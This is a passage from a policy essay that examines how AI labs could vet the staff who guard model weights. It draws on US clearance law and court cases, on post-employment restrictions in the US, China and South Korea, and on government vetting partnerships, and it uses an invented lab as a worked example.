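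Egan still had more protection than a lab employee might get. The Navy gave him its reasons, let him see the evidence and reply, and kept paying him until it removed him. He could also appeal to a separate Navy board, although the Navy removed him before that board ruled. A lab that wants the government's freedom to refuse access should also copy these protections.

Lower courts have applied *Egan* broadly. In April 2026 a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a lawsuit by a former Homeland Security employee who alleged that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier complaints of disability discrimination (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026). Goldberg writes in *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* that it is almost impossible to get a court to review whether an individual decision was correct, though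 several judges on the appeals court in Washington, DC, seem open to reconsidering the doctrine.

Fisher argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) that the case originally concerned only what Congress had meant the board to do, and that officials have since cited it to claim much wider presidential powers. If he is right, Congress could allow more review by passing an ordinary law.

### Secrecy for life

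Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who served in Vietnam, had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a critical book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over all his profits from the book.

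The CIA therefore didn't have to prove a leak, only that the review had been skipped. Harrow, the invented lab, would have a much weaker case. If its researcher Ewa published a paper without permission and the paper contained no secrets, Harrow could dismiss her but would struggle to show a loss.

People with access to sensitive compartmented information, the stricter category for intelligence material, must agree to submit their writing for government review. The standard agreement for classified information doesn't require this, but it binds people until the government releases them, which usually means for life. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld the review system after five former officials challenged its vague rules and long delays.

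### How a company and its staff get cleared

Suppose Harrow wants government clearances for all 20 of its custodians. It can't apply for them itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company can't even apply for its own approval. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and can do so only if the company needs classified information to meet a government need, so wanting to protect its own weights from spies wouldn't qualify Harrow.

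If an agency hires Harrow for classified work, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The agency sponsors Harrow, which must be a company organised and located in the United States.
2. Harrow discloses its foreign owners, debts and income. If a foreign investor can appoint a director, Harrow may have to sign an agreement that keeps the investor away from classified information.
3. Harrow's senior manager, security officer and head of insider threat work apply for clearances. The last two must be US citizens.
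4. The government decides whether the company may have access to classified information.
5. Harrow requests clearances for the staff who need that information to do the contract.

If the contract needs five custodians, Harrow can't seek clearance for the other fifteen in case they prove useful, because the rules forbid building up "a cache of cleared employees". It can start the clearance process for someone it hasn't yet employed, but only after that person has accepted a written job offer.

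Harrow would also learn little about the people the government clears. Its security officer may check that an SF-86 is complete, but may not share the answers within the company or use them for any other purpose. If Ruth, one of the custodians, declared large debts on the form, Harrow couldn't use that answer to decide whether she should guard its commercial models. The government would tell Harrow only whether she had passed.

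Harrow would have to report adverse information about its cleared staff to the government, and possible espionage to the FBI. The rulebook cites court decisions that protect contractors from defamation claims over required reports. A lab that warned a competitor about a former custodian would have less protection.

Neither Anders, the Dane on a work visa, nor Mei, the green card holder, could get an ordinary clearance. The government can give a non-citizen limited access if a specific contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. That access never covers Top Secret material or intelligence information.

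Classifying the weights themselves would get round these rules, but the 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that Harrow adapted under a military contract might qualify, but a commercial model it trained with its own money normally wouldn't. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the government reads the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as restricting such information even when a private person works it out.

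### Laws that bind people after they leave

The United States, China and South Korea all have laws that limit where some people can work after leaving a sensitive job. These laws differ in how much they leave to the employer.

| Law | Who it covers | How long | Pay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Title 50, section 3073a, as amended to December 2024 | Staff and contractors in intelligence posts that agencies select by access | For life for six countries, 30 months for others | None in the statute | Up to five years in prison, a fine, or both |
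| China: state secrets law, revised in 2024 | People whose jobs involve state secrets | One to five years, depending on the tier | Benefits or compensation under state rules | Official measures for serious breaches; up to the death penalty in the gravest cases of giving state secrets to foreign bodies |
| South Korea: strategic industries act, in force since August 2022 | Designated specialists in strategic technologies who sign a contract | Set by the contract | Set by the contract | Civil remedies for breaking the contract; at least five years in prison for intentionally leaking the technology abroad |

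#### The United States

The US law began in 2014 as a requirement to report certain jobs. Congress turned it into a ban in 2022, after a scandal over American operatives who had helped the United Arab Emirates hack phones and computers. In September 2021, three of them agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to avoid prosecution under export and computer crime laws.

The current text of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* permanently bars former holders of covered posts from certain work for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. For any other foreign government, the ban lasts 30 months. The ban also covers companies that a foreign government controls or largely funds, but only if the work relates to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security. People must report such jobs when they accept them and every year afterwards, with no end date.

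An agency can waive the ban for up to five years at a time if it finds that the job won't harm national security. Time under a waiver doesn't count towards the 30 months, so a waiver postpones the ban.

Agencies choose the covered posts by access, much as a lab would assign people to tiers. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, they consider whether a post needs a Top Secret clearance and whether its holder sees the most sensitive material regularly or only once. They must give staff between 30 and 60 days after written notice to opt out of a covered post and its restrictions. A lab could copy this opt-out period, which gives people time to consult a lawyer before they accept limits on their future work.

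A separate section of the U.S. Code imposes a similar ban on former members of the armed forces (*Prohibition on Former Members of the Armed Forces Accepting Post-service Employment*).

Neither law covers lab staff who have never worked for the government. Even if Congress extended section 3073a to custodians, many moves that worry labs would remain legal. Ruth, for example, could still guard the weights of a privately owned foreign lab that sells chatbots. She would break the law only if a foreign government controlled or largely funded the lab and her work related to security.

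#### China

China's system most resembles the SL5 tiers. Its revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, divides people who handle state secrets into core, important and general staff. When they leave, they enter a "declassification period", which lasts three to five years for core staff, two to three for important staff and one to two for general staff. During this period they may not take jobs or travel abroad in breach of the rules, and their duty of secrecy continues after it ends.

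A researcher at a private Chinese AI company comes under this law only if the job involves state secrets. Other private employers in China can bind senior managers, senior technical staff and others with secrecy duties to a non-compete for up to two years, but must pay them monthly while it lasts.

China's reported travel limits on AI researchers go further than these published rules. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans first and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. The Information reported that some staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had to hand over their passports to its parent company. These are press accounts of informal instructions, so it isn't clear how many people the instructions affect or what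 happens to someone who refuses.

#### South Korea

South Korea's law relies more on employers. The government designates strategic technologies, starting with semiconductors, displays, batteries and biotechnology. Companies that hold these technologies can sign contracts with designated specialists. The contracts can restrict moves to foreign companies in the same industry and require specialists to say where they go next. If a company fears a leak, it can ask the government for a specialist's travel records. The law covers an AI lab only for technologies the government has designated.

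An official list helps an employer justify a restriction, but the employer may still have to go to court. In July 2022, an engineer who had designed advanced memory chips left SK hynix with a two-year non-compete. He later joined Micron, an American competitor. In February 2024, with less than five months of the two years left, a Seoul court ordered him to stop working there. He faced a penalty of 10 million won, about $7,500, for each day he disobeyed.

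### What Washington has offered labs

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. That help could include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and protecting data centres.

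Under the memorandum, the partnerships "may" include vetting, but companies have no right to demand it. Agencies must carry out the memorandum under existing law, so it gives them no new powers to investigate people. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops agencies from disclosing their records on citizens and permanent residents without written consent, so a lab would probably have to ask its staff to agree to a check.

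The memorandum assigns the National Security Agency's part in the partnerships to its AI Security Center. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* places the centre within a unit that works with companies to protect networks from foreign states. That experience would help secure servers, but investigating people is different work. The memorandum doesn't name the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most clearance investigations.

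The 120 days ended on October 3. On December 8, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency was working with AI companies, which the agency said foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting". It isn't publicly known whether this work includes vetting. Help could also begin without an announcement. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a separate process between the government and AI companies remained confidential.

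The SL5 Task Force expects its government path to give the strongest assurance, but says that path may need new legal authority. Government information would also help the tiers that a lab runs itself, so a lab could start with its own checks and add that information if it became available.

Just Security proposes overriding state background-check laws. This would make private checks easier to run, but a lab would still have no access to government files. It would help more if the government, which already holds those files, did the sensitive part of the check.

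### Vetting without a clearance

Congress already requires vetting for some private employees who handle no classified information. A 2002 law requires anyone who works with certain dangerous pathogens, such as anthrax or Ebola, to pass an FBI check before getting access, including staff of private companies and universities. Approval lasts up to three years.

The FBI checks for disqualifications listed in the law, such as serious criminal convictions and illegal drug use. The law excludes nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Other foreign nationals can pass, so Anders and Mei would both be eligible under a similar rule for AI labs.

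Such a law could be limited to people with direct access to the weights of the most capable models. It would give a lab a legal basis, which its own policy doesn't provide, for turning away someone who failed. It would also avoid the need to classify the weights, since classification could stop much of a research team from using them.

The pathogen check is much less thorough than a security clearance investigation. It depends heavily on databases and would be unlikely to catch a recruit with a clean record. A version for AI labs would need to add intelligence about foreign recruitment, and Congress would have to decide how much of it a rejected person could see.

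### How much better is the government's information?

If Ewa reports contact with a former classmate, Harrow can look up the classmate's employer and publications. The best reason for involving the government is that it may know whether the classmate works for an intelligence service.

Constantin reports that labs have tried to narrow the gap by hiring from US intelligence agencies. The chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on threats from foreign states, says large technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries. Former intelligence officers know how intelligence services recruit people, which helps a lab train its staff and ask better questions, but they can't bring classified files with them.

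The government's information also has to reach someone who acts on it. Teixeira had a Top Secret clearance. An Air Force investigation in 2023 found that his supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, and that some of them had deliberately not reported everything they knew. A cleared custodian could misuse their access in the same way, so a lab would still need dual authorisation.

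### Foreign staff and delay

Requiring full clearances would shut out most of a lab's foreign researchers, including permanent residents. As with a citizens-only rule, the loss would be much greater among researchers than among custodians. A check like the one for people who handle pathogens would exclude far fewer people, provided the government didn't refuse anyone for their nationality alone.

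Delay would be a problem even for citizens. In late 2024, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took about eight months on average. If Harrow replaced five custodians a year and each replacement waited eight months, about three of its 20 custodian posts would be empty on average. The government can give citizens temporary access to classified information while it finishes a check, normally for no more than a year. Harrow could do something similar by pairing new custodians with approved ones.

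Waiting times for background checks may be falling. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency says AI is cutting the checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described using AI for very small decisions before a person takes over. If this speeds up the whole process, delay will become a weak objection for simple cases, but it will still matter for people with complicated foreign ties, whose cases need more human judgement.

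### Who would control the lab?

An agency that decides who may guard the weights also has power over the company. It could delay staff approvals while it negotiated with the company over something else. It could also put pressure on the company's leaders, because under the Code of Federal Regulations a company can keep its access to classified information only if its senior manager keeps a clearance. If the government withdrew that clearance, the company would have to replace the manager or risk losing its classified contracts.

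Disputes between the government and labs already happen. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's models from its supply chain after the company refused to drop certain limits on their military use. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court held that September that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security. The White House memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. A lab that lost a contract in such a dispute could still sell to other customers, but if it also needed government approval for each custodian, it might be unable to staff its server rooms.

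A statute could reduce this risk by limiting the agency to specified security grounds and giving it a deadline. The lab should be able to keep existing custodians in place during a dispute unless the agency has evidence against a particular person.

### Critics and whistleblowers

Government vetting could also make staff afraid to speak. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented government whistleblowers, sued after the Trump administration revoked his security clearance, alleging that it did so to punish him for representing people whose interests conflicted with the government's. On December 23, 2025, a federal judge granted him a preliminary injunction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the judge accepted that courts can't second-guess predictions about security risks. But he held that they can review whether the government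 revoked a clearance by unconstitutional means, in this case without considering Zaid individually.

The injunction still allows the government to revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. The government appealed, and an appeals court heard the case on May 14, 2026. Its decision was still pending in June. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation that supports Zaid, argues that retaliatory revocations would discourage lawyers from taking politically sensitive cases.

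The same day, a Justice Department lawyer defending presidential orders against four law firms told the appeals court that judges couldn't review a denial of clearances, even if it targeted all Asians or all Catholics (Curriden, 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). If the courts accepted this, an agency could refuse to clear any custodian of Chinese descent, and a judge couldn't overturn the refusal. Harrow would break civil rights law if it did the same on its own initiative.

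Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that, in a related dispute, a divided appeals court sided in July 2026 with intelligence officers dismissed because of their work on diversity and accessibility. The court ruled that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must let the officers appeal, but it did not give them their jobs back. Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports that the government asked the full court to review the ruling.

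For a lab employee, the danger is greatest when a safety concern also embarrasses the government. Suppose Ruth learns that Harrow has supplied an agency with a model that failed a safety test. If she reports it and then loses her approval, she may never find out whether her report was the reason. Harrow's promise not to punish her wouldn't help, because Harrow wouldn't have made the decision.

One way to limit this risk is to have the agency only advise. With Ruth's consent, it would tell Harrow whether it had a concern, and Harrow would decide whether to keep her in the job. But Harrow would rarely overrule a warning, because its managers would look reckless if Ruth later turned out to be a spy. She would therefore need a right to appeal the warning to someone outside the agency who could see the classified evidence.
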